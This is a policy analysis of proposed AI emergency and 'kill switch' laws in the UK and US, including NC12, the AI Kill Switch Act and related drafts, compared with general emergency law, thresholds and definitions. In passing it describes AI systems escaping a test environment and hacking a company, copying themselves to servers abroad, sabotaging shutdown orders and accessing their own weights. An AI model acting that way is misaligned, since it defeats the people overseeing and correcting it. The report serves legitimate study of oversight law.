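# Objections to dedicated AI emergency laws: outdated definitions, the wrong crisis and a lower bar for use

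## The laws and bills being compared

A dedicated AI emergency law is a statute, or part of one, that gives a government emergency powers specifically over AI systems. The usual example is a power to order a company to switch off a model or shut down a data centre (a warehouse of computers that run models). Since 2024, campaign groups, legislators and one leading AI company have drafted or called for such laws in the United Kingdom and the United States. None of these proposals has become law.

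Judging one of these drafts means choosing between two ways to prepare for an AI crisis. A government can rely on existing law, or the legislature can write a law for AI in advance. Existing law includes general emergency laws, which cover emergencies of any kind, such as the UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It also includes general-purpose powers, which legislators created for another subject but officials can apply to AI, as the US Commerce Department did with export control in June 2026.

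Critics of dedicated AI emergency laws object that such a law will define dangerous AI in terms that soon go out of date, prepare the government for a crisis that does not come, and make intervention routine by lowering the bar for it. Defenders reply to all three objections that a government without a dedicated law will still act in an AI crisis, using general laws that do worse on every count. If they are right, a fault in a draft AI law counts against it only when the general law that would otherwise apply does not have the same fault.

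### The parts of an emergency power

An emergency power has six parts, and two drafts that look alike in a headline can differ on all of them.

An emergency law gives the power to a head of state, a named minister, an agency or sometimes a court. The trigger is the set of facts that must exist, or that the holder of the power must believe exist, before the holder may use it. A judge can check whether a fact existed, but if the statute requires only reasonable belief, the judge can do little more than ask whether the belief was reasonable. The threshold, which critics call the bar, is how serious, likely and imminent the harm must be for the facts to satisfy the trigger.

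The next feature is the orders a law permits, which can range from handing over logs to closing a building. Duration covers both how long a single order lasts and how long the power itself remains in force. A sunset clause ends the power on a set date unless the legislature renews the law. The last feature is review, meaning who checks the decision, how soon, and whether they can overturn it or only criticize it.

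### The general law: Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act

Part 2 of the 2004 Act lets the UK government make emergency regulations, which are temporary laws that take effect before Parliament has voted on them. Section 19 defines an emergency mostly by its effects. It covers an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, and war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. The Act lists what counts as damage to human welfare, including loss of life, damage to property, and disruption of money, food, water, energy, communications, transport or health services. The definition does not mention AI, but the cause of an emergency is irrelevant for most purposes, although a government relying on the security part of the definition would have to show war or terrorism.

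The King makes the regulations by Order in Council, in practice on ministers' advice. If arranging the Order would cause serious delay, a senior minister may make them alone. Either way, the emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen, the regulations must be necessary to deal with some aspect of it, and the need must be urgent. Whoever makes the regulations must begin them with a statement that describes the emergency and declares that these conditions are met.

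The regulations can do almost anything that an Act of Parliament could do. They can requisition or destroy property, with or without compensation, ban travel and gatherings, create offences and suspend other statutes. The Act requires their effect to be in due proportion to the emergency, and they may not conscript anyone, ban strikes, create an offence carrying more than three months in prison, or amend Part 2 itself or the Human Rights Act 1998.

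These broad powers are tightly limited. The minister must lay the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and they lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Parliament can also amend them or end them early. Even with approval, they lapse after 30 days. The government may then make new ones, but it must repeat the whole procedure.

Ministers may use Part 2 to duplicate a power that exists elsewhere in law only if relying on the existing power would risk serious delay, or if that power might not be effective enough. If an AI bill created a dedicated shutdown power, a minister who wanted to make the same order under Part 2 would therefore first need one of these reasons for not relying on the dedicated power.

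In 2026 the government invited views for a review of the Act. As a middle course, it could amend this general law so that it works better for AI, without writing a separate one.

### The proposals

The oldest text is a model bill, a draft written in the hope that a legislator will adopt it. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published it in 2024 as the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It proposed a new federal agency to license the most capable AI, along with emergency powers to halt dangerous AI work. Congress has not enacted it.

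In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, called for the UK government to have emergency powers over AI. This was most of a year before a run of incidents put "kill switch" in the headlines.

New clause 12 (NC12) put the British idea into statutory wording. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, proposed it as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, a government bill that updates the UK's cross-sector cyber rules. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists eleven co-sponsors: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. Sobel worked on the amendment with the campaign group ControlAI, and in its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* he argues that superintelligent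 AI beyond human control could do as much harm as a nuclear strike.

NC12 would allow regulations to give the Secretary of State a shutdown power. No one could order a shutdown under the clause until those regulations were made. The regulations would also have to give data centre operators standing duties to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to the Secretary of State, rehearse shutdowns, and complete a post-mortem before restarting. Breaching these duties would be a criminal offence. The Secretary of State would report to Parliament every six months on what might cause an AI emergency. ControlAI presents the clause as possibly the first legal definition of superintelligence, but the relevant wording appears only in the list of topics for those reports, and the shutdown power does not depend on it.

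Set beside Part 2 of the 2004 Act, the clause looks like this.

| Part of the power | Civil Contingencies Act, Part 2 | NC12 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | The King in Council, or a senior minister where that would cause serious delay | The Secretary of State, once regulations confer the power |
| Trigger | An emergency, defined mostly by its effects, that has happened, is happening or is about to happen | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI in a data centre caused or contributed to a compromise of network systems |
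| Threshold | Threat of serious damage, and an urgent need to act | A "catastrophic risk" |
| Permitted orders | Nearly anything an Act of Parliament could do | Shutdown of data centres or AI systems, with further powers where an operator breaches its duties |
| Duration | 30 days at most, then new regulations | No fixed end; a post-mortem comes before restart |
| Review | Approval by both Houses within seven days of laying, or the regulations lapse | A report to Parliament within seven days and, if ministers can arrange it, a debate |

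The general law is stricter on the last two rows. Under NC12, Parliament would be told about a shutdown and would probably debate it, but would have no vote that could end it. The clause lets the High Court vary or cancel requirements and order compensation, but only under the enforcement powers, which a minister may use when an operator is breaking its duties or seems about to. The clause provides no special appeal against the original shutdown order, so the operator would have only ordinary judicial review.

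The standing duties are a reason to have a dedicated law. Emergency regulations under the 2004 Act could order a data centre to close, but they would come too late to ensure that anyone had built a shutdown switch or practised using it.

In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones took up the idea in an amendment to the same bill. *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported the amendment on 3 September. According to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (2026), he called the powers a "vital safety net" that would halt a runaway system before it could compromise critical infrastructure. Other amendments he proposed to the bill would have limited ministers' discretion by preventing them from rewriting parts of the Act by regulation and requiring public consultation before general directions.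 The government rejected the shutdown proposal within days.

The American counterpart is the AI Kill Switch Act, which is still a bill. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, the same week news broke that an OpenAI model had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Under the bill, as described in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or fully shut down a model. They would also have to report incidents and preserve forensic records. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order the shutdown of a system judged capable of "catastrophic harm", after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Like NC12, the bill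 combines a duty to build in a means of shutdown with a power to use it.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had been circulating a draft bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. The draft would require the government to show an imminent catastrophic risk in court before it could block a model, whereas under NC12 the minister acts first and explains afterwards. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, and The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the company promised to rewrite that wording.

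The most recent addition is a set of recommendations from California, made in November 2026. They are not a bill and create no power unless legislators act on them.

### What Parliament and the government did in 2026

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill began in the Commons, had its second reading in January 2026 and was carried over into the new parliamentary session in May. MPs debated NC12 at report stage on 16 June, together with a large group of other amendments. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that Sobel began his speech on NC12 by saying that Greater London is Europe's largest data centre market, and that having the buildings in Britain allows a British government to regulate them. Earlier in the debate Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, had pointed to the opposite risk, that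 Washington could cut British users off from American models, as it had just done with one of Anthropic's.

NC12 never came to a vote, so the House of Commons has neither approved nor voted down a shutdown power for AI. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records the day's three divisions, on a digital sovereignty strategy, a register of hostile foreign powers, and the sharing of information with countries that cannot guarantee a fair trial. The government won all three, and the bill passed its third reading without a division. The Lords version of the bill dates from the next day, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

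The government responded to the Lords proposal on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", as Lloyd (2026) reported for the Press Association in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by*. According to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the government reasoned that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the same system stayed available or was developed elsewhere. Hale (2026) put this more bluntly in the TechRadar headline *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, referring to superintelligences from the United States.

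The government's reason, that systems abroad are out of reach, is separate from the three objections. It would apply even to a bill that defined AI perfectly, foresaw the right crisis and set a very high bar for use, and it applies equally to emergency regulations under the 2004 Act. Because it concerns how effective any British shutdown order would be, whichever statute the order rests on, it cannot help a legislator choose between a general law and a dedicated one. It is also only partly right. It applies to a model that attacks from servers in another country, but much less to one that runs in a London data centre or to a foreign model that a British hospital or power company has connected to its own systems.

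The government seems to accept the last point, because it was already seeking a power that covers it. A week before the refusal, UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) set out clauses from the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra on "vendor-related directions". These would let the Secretary of State order a specified organisation, such as the operator of an essential service, to stop using, remove, disable or modify a supplier's goods or services where their use could create a risk to national security. The supplier could be established anywhere in the world. The direction must be necessary and proportionate, and the Secretary of State may require the recipient to keep it secret. The clauses are not specific to AI, so they would create a new general-purpose power. The Secretary of State could use it to remove a foreign model from British infrastructure,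 but not to stop the model from running.

On 19 October the government added an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as finding out how AI cyber security incidents happen and preventing repeats, with secondary legislation and a consultation with industry to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, is more critical, describing it as very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. Both accounts describe a power to investigate, whereas NC12 and Lord Clement-Jones sought a power to order shutdowns. The amendment is also hard to reconcile with the September refusal. If the location of foreign developers makes a shutdown order futile, it must also make an inspection order difficult, since both need the cooperation of the company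 or its home government.

Part of this package had already been proposed in June. One amendment in the Commons group would have sent technical information about AI-related incidents to the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, within 72 hours. The October announcement also limited the sharing of information abroad to European partners and the Five Eyes intelligence allies. One of the amendments the government defeated in June dealt with the same general subject. Ministers have therefore been willing to return to ideas that failed in the Commons, but so far not to the shutdown power.

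### Who makes the objections

The closest match in print to the three objections is *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an essay published in the legal publication Lawfare on 20 October 2026. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain that kill-switch proposals leave it unclear who gives the order, what the order shuts off and when it is justified. In this report's terms, those are faults in the holder of the power, the permitted orders, and the trigger with its threshold. The complaint about what gets shut off leads to the problem of definition, and the one about justification leads to the problem of the bar for use.

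CyberScoop's opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* attacks the American bill mainly on security grounds. The Clipper Chip was a US government scheme of the 1990s for encryption with built-in access for the authorities, and the piece argues that a compulsory off-switch would likewise endanger the infrastructure it is supposed to protect. Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) also opposes mandatory switches, and treats the scenario behind the bill, a rogue AI that disables air traffic control and locks out its operators, as science fiction. That remark comes closer to the wrong-crisis objection than anything else in these pieces. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo and so has a commercial interest in the question, told ITPro that he welcomed the Lords proposal but thought it solved only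 half the problem, because Britain would still depend on foreign technology firms.

Alan Rozenshtein makes the defenders' comparative reply, though about a different power. In a Lawfare essay on the June export-control order, summarised in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), he argues that the US government already has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when, or by what standard, to use it. Anyone who fears that a dedicated law would give the state a kill switch has to address his point that the US government already has one.

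Much of the case against dedicated AI emergency laws relies on evidence from other areas of law and policy. The argument about outdated definitions draws on writing about ordinary AI regulation, where regulators must decide which models are covered but seldom have to do so within hours. The wrong-crisis argument takes most of its evidence from pandemic planning. The claim that emergency powers become routine rests on the history of anti-terrorism statutes and of national emergencies in the United States. It applies to AI only by analogy, because no government has yet held a dedicated AI shutdown power long enough to overuse it.

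## Checking whether the definition of dangerous AI will go out of date

An emergency law for AI has to specify which AI it covers, and the objection is that this definition will go out of date. Drafters choose a feature that is associated with danger at the time, such as the amount of computing used to develop a model or its developer's revenue. The technology then changes faster than the legislature amends the law, so after a few years some dangerous systems lack the feature and some harmless ones have it. A minister may then have no power over the system causing a crisis, while a small company with an ordinary product has to rehearse shutdowns.

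No dedicated AI emergency law is in force, so the nearest evidence on whether a definition will go out of date is the record of the compute threshold, which governments have relied on heavily in ordinary AI regulation since 2023. A compute threshold is a legal cutoff set at a given number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

### Where governments have drawn the line

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the line at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros, and required developers above it to report to the federal government. For models that learn mainly from biological sequences such as DNA, the line was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that both numbers were placeholders. The order's main definition described dangerous models by what they could do, such as making it much easier for a non-expert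 to build a biological weapon. The Commerce Department was supposed to turn that description into technical conditions and keep them up to date, and the numbers applied only until it set those conditions.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its placeholder threshold remained in use. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces the high compute thresholds in later American bills to Biden's order. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that makes large developers publish safety frameworks, also uses 10^26. The statutory text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, includes computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in that total.

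The EU set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, and relies on it less. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra duties. The European Commission can also apply those duties to a model below the threshold, and it can change the threshold as efficiency improves. The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the field, as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models on record.

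A simple estimate shows where a given model falls. Training compute is about 6 × parameters × training tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model reads a token, a multiplication and an addition, and in about four more when the training software works out how to adjust it. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the sum is

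6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

That model is over the European line but uses less than a fifth of what the American one allows.

### How quickly a fixed line goes out of date

Engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training compute. If efficiency triples each year, an ability that once took 10^26 operations will take 10^26 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, three years later. A developer who previously had to cross both thresholds to reach that ability could then reach it without crossing either.

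Tripling is close to a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, or about 2.7 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) suggests faster progress. It estimates the capabilities of many models on a common scale and compares them with training compute and release dates. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. For the models that made the best use of their compute, the figure is about ninefold.

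| Efficiency gain per year | What a 10^26 ability needs after three years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3 years 4 months |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2 years 1 month |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 9 times | 1.4 × 10^23 | 13 months |

These rates are very uncertain. The sixfold estimate ranges from 1, which would mean no ageing, to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives 2 to 6 times a year, a figure from a 2024 study.

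*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) is more sceptical. Its experiments left an apparent gap of 290 times or more between Ho's total and its own results. Efficiency gains depended heavily on scale, and at very small scales ten years of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain. At the scale of 2023's models, 72% of the progress (on a logarithmic scale) came from the switch to the transformer architecture that today's language models use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and amount of data. If this is right, a very cheap dangerous model is less likely than the sixfold figure suggests, and a compute line goes out of date in jumps, so a clause that lowered it by a fixed fraction every year would be wrong in most years. But these experiments cover only pre-training, the first and longest phase of training. The capability-based estimate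 is more relevant to a legislator because it also reflects what developers do to a model afterwards.

The largest training runs are growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and have probably already passed 10^26 operations. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26.

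As models become more efficient, a fixed threshold can miss dangerous ones, and as they grow, it can cover models that are no longer dangerous. Which error matters depends on what makes a model dangerous. If danger depends on absolute ability, such as knowing enough to help someone make a weapon, efficiency gains let dangerous models fall below the threshold, while most models above it are still worth covering. If a model is dangerous only while it is ahead of everyone else's defences, the threshold covers more and more models to which the world has already adapted. The objection includes both errors, and both are real, but a critic who gives them equal weight is using two theories of danger at once.

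California's legislators had to choose between these errors in 2024, while drafting SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. The version that the state senate passed in May covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations, which would have included newer models that needed less computing power. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped the performance test and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million, which would have excluded cheaper models. An agency could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, but only a new statute could have changed the dollar threshold.

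Developers can also make a model more capable in ways that a count of training operations barely reflects. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens of such answers takes 9 × 10^23 operations, less than a tenth of the European threshold, yet the small model picks up much of what the large one can do. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever led to success, can add a great deal of skill with far less computing than the original training run. A finished model also does better on hard problems if it uses more computing on each one, by reasoning at length or making many attempts. Training thresholds don't count this computing, so a model that is weak for one user can be strong for another with a bigger budget.

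The Chinese company DeepSeek had combined all three by January 2025. Its technical report for the V3 model gives 37 billion parameters active on each token and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers and that rivalled the leading American reasoning model of the time. It also distilled R1 into much smaller models.

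Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), defend compute thresholds as a first filter, because compute goes together with capability, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can check it. They would use the threshold to pick models for closer examination, not to decide by itself what a developer must do. Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), argues that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a number written into law. She prefers thresholds that move with the field, alongside an index that combines compute with other signs of risk. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that every threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and that governments set speed limits at 65 miles an hour anyway. The comparison is fair about arbitrariness but does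 not address thresholds going out of date, because a car at 65 is about as dangerous this year as it was last year.

Heim and Koessler's defence depends on a second stage in which somebody examines the model properly. Regulators ordinarily have time for that, but a minister with a few hours to act may not. And if the law excludes a model just under the threshold, no later examination can bring it under the law. A threshold that works as a filter in a reporting law can become the entire test in an emergency law, where Hooker's criticism is much harder to answer.

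### The definitions in the emergency proposals

The 2024 model bill from the Center for AI Policy is the most visibly dated. Every system trained with fewer than 10^24 operations starts in a low-concern tier, which imposes no duties. Developers of systems above that threshold must register their training plans and test the systems every month. A score of 80% on any listed benchmark moves a system into the high-concern tier, where the developer needs separate permits for hardware, training, deployment and possession of the weights (the file that holds the parameters).

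The 10^24 threshold is very low by today's standards. The largest training runs probably use over a hundred times as much compute. By the formula above, a model with 12 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens exceeds the threshold, and a model of that size can run on a good gaming computer. Zvi Mowshowitz already thought the threshold was too low when the bill came out, as he wrote in *RTFB*, a clause-by-clause reading of the bill. The 80% mark also becomes easier to reach over time, since each generation of models scores higher on old tests. The parts of the definition written in words rather than numbers have lasted better. The high-concern tier also covers systems with a capability that could pose major security risks, and systems at or near the frontier of development. The drafters left the extremely high-concern category undefined and gave the new agency twelve months to define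 it. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* page lists a successor bill from April 2025, so the original was the group's current draft for about a year.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) uses dollar thresholds to define which AI systems and companies it covers. A "covered technology" is an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing at the prevailing American cloud price. Orders can go only to a "covered entity", which is a company that operates a covered technology or a system that includes one, offers it to third parties through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. These details may soon matter because Ted Lieu, the bill's sponsor and the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, according to Broadband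 Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

A dollar line goes out of date faster than a compute line. At the sixfold rate, an ability that costs $100 million to train this year costs about $17 million next year, even if cloud prices stay the same. Computing also tends to get cheaper. For comparison, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses a long-run improvement in chips of 32-fold in ten years, or 1.4 times a year. If cloud prices follow, $100 million buys more operations every year, so the line rises in compute terms while the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls. The bill does not specify which year's price counts, whereas SB 1047 fixed it at the start of training. If the Secretary of Homeland Security used the price on the day of an order, the law could stop covering an old model just because prices had dropped.

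The revenue test depends less on technology, but it has gaps from the first day. A company whose model starts selling well in March is not covered until the following January at the earliest. One that trains in private and sells nothing, or gives its model away, may never be covered. But if a company already qualifies through a public product, the natural reading of the bill is that its duties also apply to the company's unreleased models. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu justifies the bill by the move from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions, such as executing financial transactions or controlling transport, but neither training cost nor revenue measures how much a system can do without a person.

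Revenue tests are nevertheless spreading. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports one in the draft Great American AI Act, a federal bill on frontier models that otherwise stays close to the definitions in state law. In a June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The company conceded that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, and that a capability test may then make sense.

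After Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October, the technology investor David Sacks objected that its 10^25 threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Kumar and Manning's forecast supports him as far as compute goes. But a second test like the one in the June framework would exempt most startups, so the strength of his objection depends on whether the bill has one.

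NC12 sets no compute or dollar threshold. UK Parliament's text of the clause defines an "AI system" as a machine-based system that can infer from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, or how to influence its surroundings, in pursuit of some objective. That covers chatbots, but also spam filters, weather models and film recommendation software. Because the definition is so broad, it will still cover dangerous models however efficient they become.

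The phrase "used or deployed" then narrows the clause. An AI system counts only if somebody has made it available to a substantial number of individuals in the UK, or to providers and operators of essential services. A model that a developer is still testing on its own machines, with a few dozen staff, may meet neither condition. The minister could not close the data centre instead, because the definition of an emergency contains the same phrase. But the duty to install shutdown equipment covers data centres used for training as well as deployment, so a data centre with a dangerous unreleased model would have a working switch that the minister had no power to order anyone to use.

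The phrase is a bad fit, but not because of its age. It would have left out an internal model in 2016, just as it does now and will in 2036. Review clauses and updating powers would not have caught this problem, but a committee could quickly fix it by adding models that a developer trains or operates for itself. NC12's reliance on data centres, however, could go out of date if dangerous models come to run on ordinary office computers.

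| Text | What brings a system or company within it | Who can change that | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | More than 10^26 training operations, later tuning included | The legislature | Efficient models escape |
| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 | The Commission, for the number | Needs a fresh judgement for each model under the line |
| 2024 model bill | 10^24 operations, then benchmarks and capabilities | The new agency | Catches small models |
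| AI Kill Switch Act | $100 million of computing, third-party access and $500 million of revenue | The Secretary of Homeland Security, yearly | Efficient models and private developers escape |
| NC12 | Nearly any software that infers, if widely available or in essential services | Parliament | Internal models escape |

### What each remedy costs

Drafters know that numbers go out of date, and most of these texts include some protection against it. The most thorough protection is a functional definition, which describes a system by what it can do or what harm it causes. The fullest British example is in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft that would ban superintelligence outright. It defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage the United Kingdom's security because it can neutralise, get round or subvert the armed forces, the government,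 the intelligence services and the police. This definition will still accurately describe a dangerous machine in thirty years.

The drawback is that the draft has to rely on vague warning signs, because nobody can safely test whether a system could defeat the army. It has ministers list "precursor" skills, beginning with hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. Developers must take precautions against any "material" improvement in these skills, meaning one that someone with relevant expertise would consider a meaningful increase. Two experts could easily disagree about that, which matters because the bill's main offences carry up to life in prison. Drafters can reduce the vagueness by naming particular tests and scores, but those scores will go out of date, as the 80% mark in the model bill did.

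Delegated updating leaves the number in the law and lets a minister or agency change it. According to *Legal Considerations*, an agency can act faster than Congress and usually knows more about the subject, but a statute has greater democratic legitimacy and is harder to overturn in court. The Kill Switch Act delegates broadly. The Secretary must update the definitions of both covered technology and covered entity within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The bill lists factors to consider, including the burden on small businesses, the capabilities of the technology, and any other factor the Secretary finds relevant. The official who may order a shutdown would therefore also decide who can receive such an order. SB 1047 delegated much less. Its agency could change only the compute numbers, and the old numbers stayed in force if the agency missed its deadline.

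American courts may not accept a broad delegation. They no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, and under the major questions doctrine they expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. The 2024 model bill tried to avoid this problem by declaring that Congress meant to delegate broadly. It also barred courts from setting aside a rule that tightened a definition unless there was clear and convincing evidence that doing so posed no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority. If Congress struck down a rule, the agency could issue another that differed by 20% on one material point and treat it as new. These provisions show how much control a legislature may have to give up to keep a definition current. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute called the bill the most authoritarian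 piece of technology legislation he had read in his career. Zvi, who supported much of it, thought the 20% provision should be removed.

Even then, the update may come late. Mark and Scher (2025) warn in *Governing AI R&D* that the procedures agencies must follow may be too slow for AI. At the sixfold rate, a threshold that an agency resets every January is effectively six times weaker by December.

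A scheduled review preserves more democratic control, because the reviewer only recommends changes. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology suggests new definitions every year from 2027, and the legislature can adopt them or do nothing. The wording of the reviewer's instructions also matters. The model bill required its agency to check each year whether the thresholds for high concern were adequate and to fix any that were not. Zvi pointed out that the agency should also have to ask whether they were still necessary. Without that second question, the law's scope only grows. NC12's six-monthly reports would not help, because they cover the causes of AI emergencies, not the clause's definitions.

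A sunset clause forces the legislature to act, but its date has no connection with the state of the technology. A legislature short of time can renew the old wording, and if it misses the date, the law lapses, possibly during a crisis. A drafter could keep the deadline without that risk by letting only the numerical threshold expire, with a functional definition applying until the legislature sets a new threshold.

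Some proposals avoid fixed numbers by comparing models with each other, as the EU does with high-impact capabilities. Kumar and Manning estimate that a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run to date would cover 14 to 16 models every year. But as the largest run grows, older models would fall below the threshold even if they were no safer, and a developer couldn't tell whether its model was covered without knowing what its rivals had trained. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends covering large AI developers as companies, rather than particular models or uses. The list of large developers changes more slowly than the list of dangerous models, so this definition would last longer. It works well for licensing and reporting but less well for an emergency, because the dangerous system may be a stolen or freely downloaded copy held by somebody no regulator has heard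 of.

### The reply from general emergency law

General emergency law avoids the problem of outdated definitions. The Civil Contingencies Act predates modern language models, but Part 2 defines an emergency by the damage, not the technology causing it. It would therefore apply to a model that was shutting down the electricity grid, whatever the model's size, cost or owner. On this point alone, general law clearly does better than any bill that relies on a numerical threshold.

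It works less well before any damage appears. Suppose a model copies itself from its developer's servers to a computer abroad and then does nothing. One government lawyer could argue that an uncontrolled copy in itself threatens serious damage, and another that nothing has yet happened to anyone's welfare. They would be arguing this for the first time, under pressure. A dedicated law can settle the question beforehand. The Kill Switch Act, for example, covers incidents in which a system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down or gains unauthorised access to its own weights, even if no damage results.

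A drafter can have some of both, because the standing duties and the shutdown order in a dedicated law need different kinds of definition. Companies have to know in advance whether they must install a switch and practise using it, so the duties need a clear line, even if somebody has to redraw it every year. If that line is out of date, some companies will be less prepared than they should be. A shutdown order concerns one known system on one day, so it can be based on what that system is doing. An outdated line is far more serious for the order, since it can leave the government unable to shut the system down. The Kill Switch Act uses the same definition of a covered entity for both. NC12 separates them but gets them the wrong way round, applying its broader wording to the duties and its narrower wording to the order.

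## Checking whether the law prepares for the wrong crisis

An emergency law could have an accurate, up-to-date definition of dangerous AI and still prepare for a crisis that never happens. Its drafters also have to guess what will go wrong, who will be able to stop it, and how much time there will be. If they guess badly, a minister may have undisputed authority over the right system but no useful order to give, and revising the definition of AI would not help.

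All preparation involves some guess about the coming crisis, because nobody can install equipment or rehearse for an unspecified event. How much of a draft law would still work in a different crisis therefore matters far more than whether it assumes a particular one.

### The crisis behind each proposal

Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026) records that Alex Sobel told MPs, two weeks before they debated NC12, that the switch would cover two threats: AI-driven cyber-attacks and the development of superintelligent AI that uses British data centres. Ministers could use it when things had gone wrong, or when there was enough evidence that they would.

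The clause is narrower than the speech. In the UK Parliament's text, the trigger is a network compromise to which AI in a data centre has contributed. The compromise must already have happened, even if the catastrophe it threatens has not. Evidence that a company was about to finish a superintelligent system would not be enough, nor would a chatbot that was teaching people to make a pathogen but had not broken into anything. A government lawyer might argue that a data centre whose staff have lost control of a model has suffered an "operational compromise", a phrase the clause leaves undefined, but that would be a weak argument to rely on in the middle of an emergency.

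Sobel wrote a law for cyber-attacks, though he may have had little choice. He was amending a bill on network security, and an amendment has to stay within the scope of its bill.

By mid-August, Lord Clement-Jones's version, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), had already dropped one of these assumptions. It extended the shutdown power to AI systems "deployed on a substantial scale", wherever they run, and put the duties to install equipment and rehearse on AI providers as well as data centre operators. It also redefined an emergency to cover any AI operating from a data centre. A minister could therefore close a site because of an unreleased model, which NC12 would not have allowed. But the emergency still had to begin with a compromised network.

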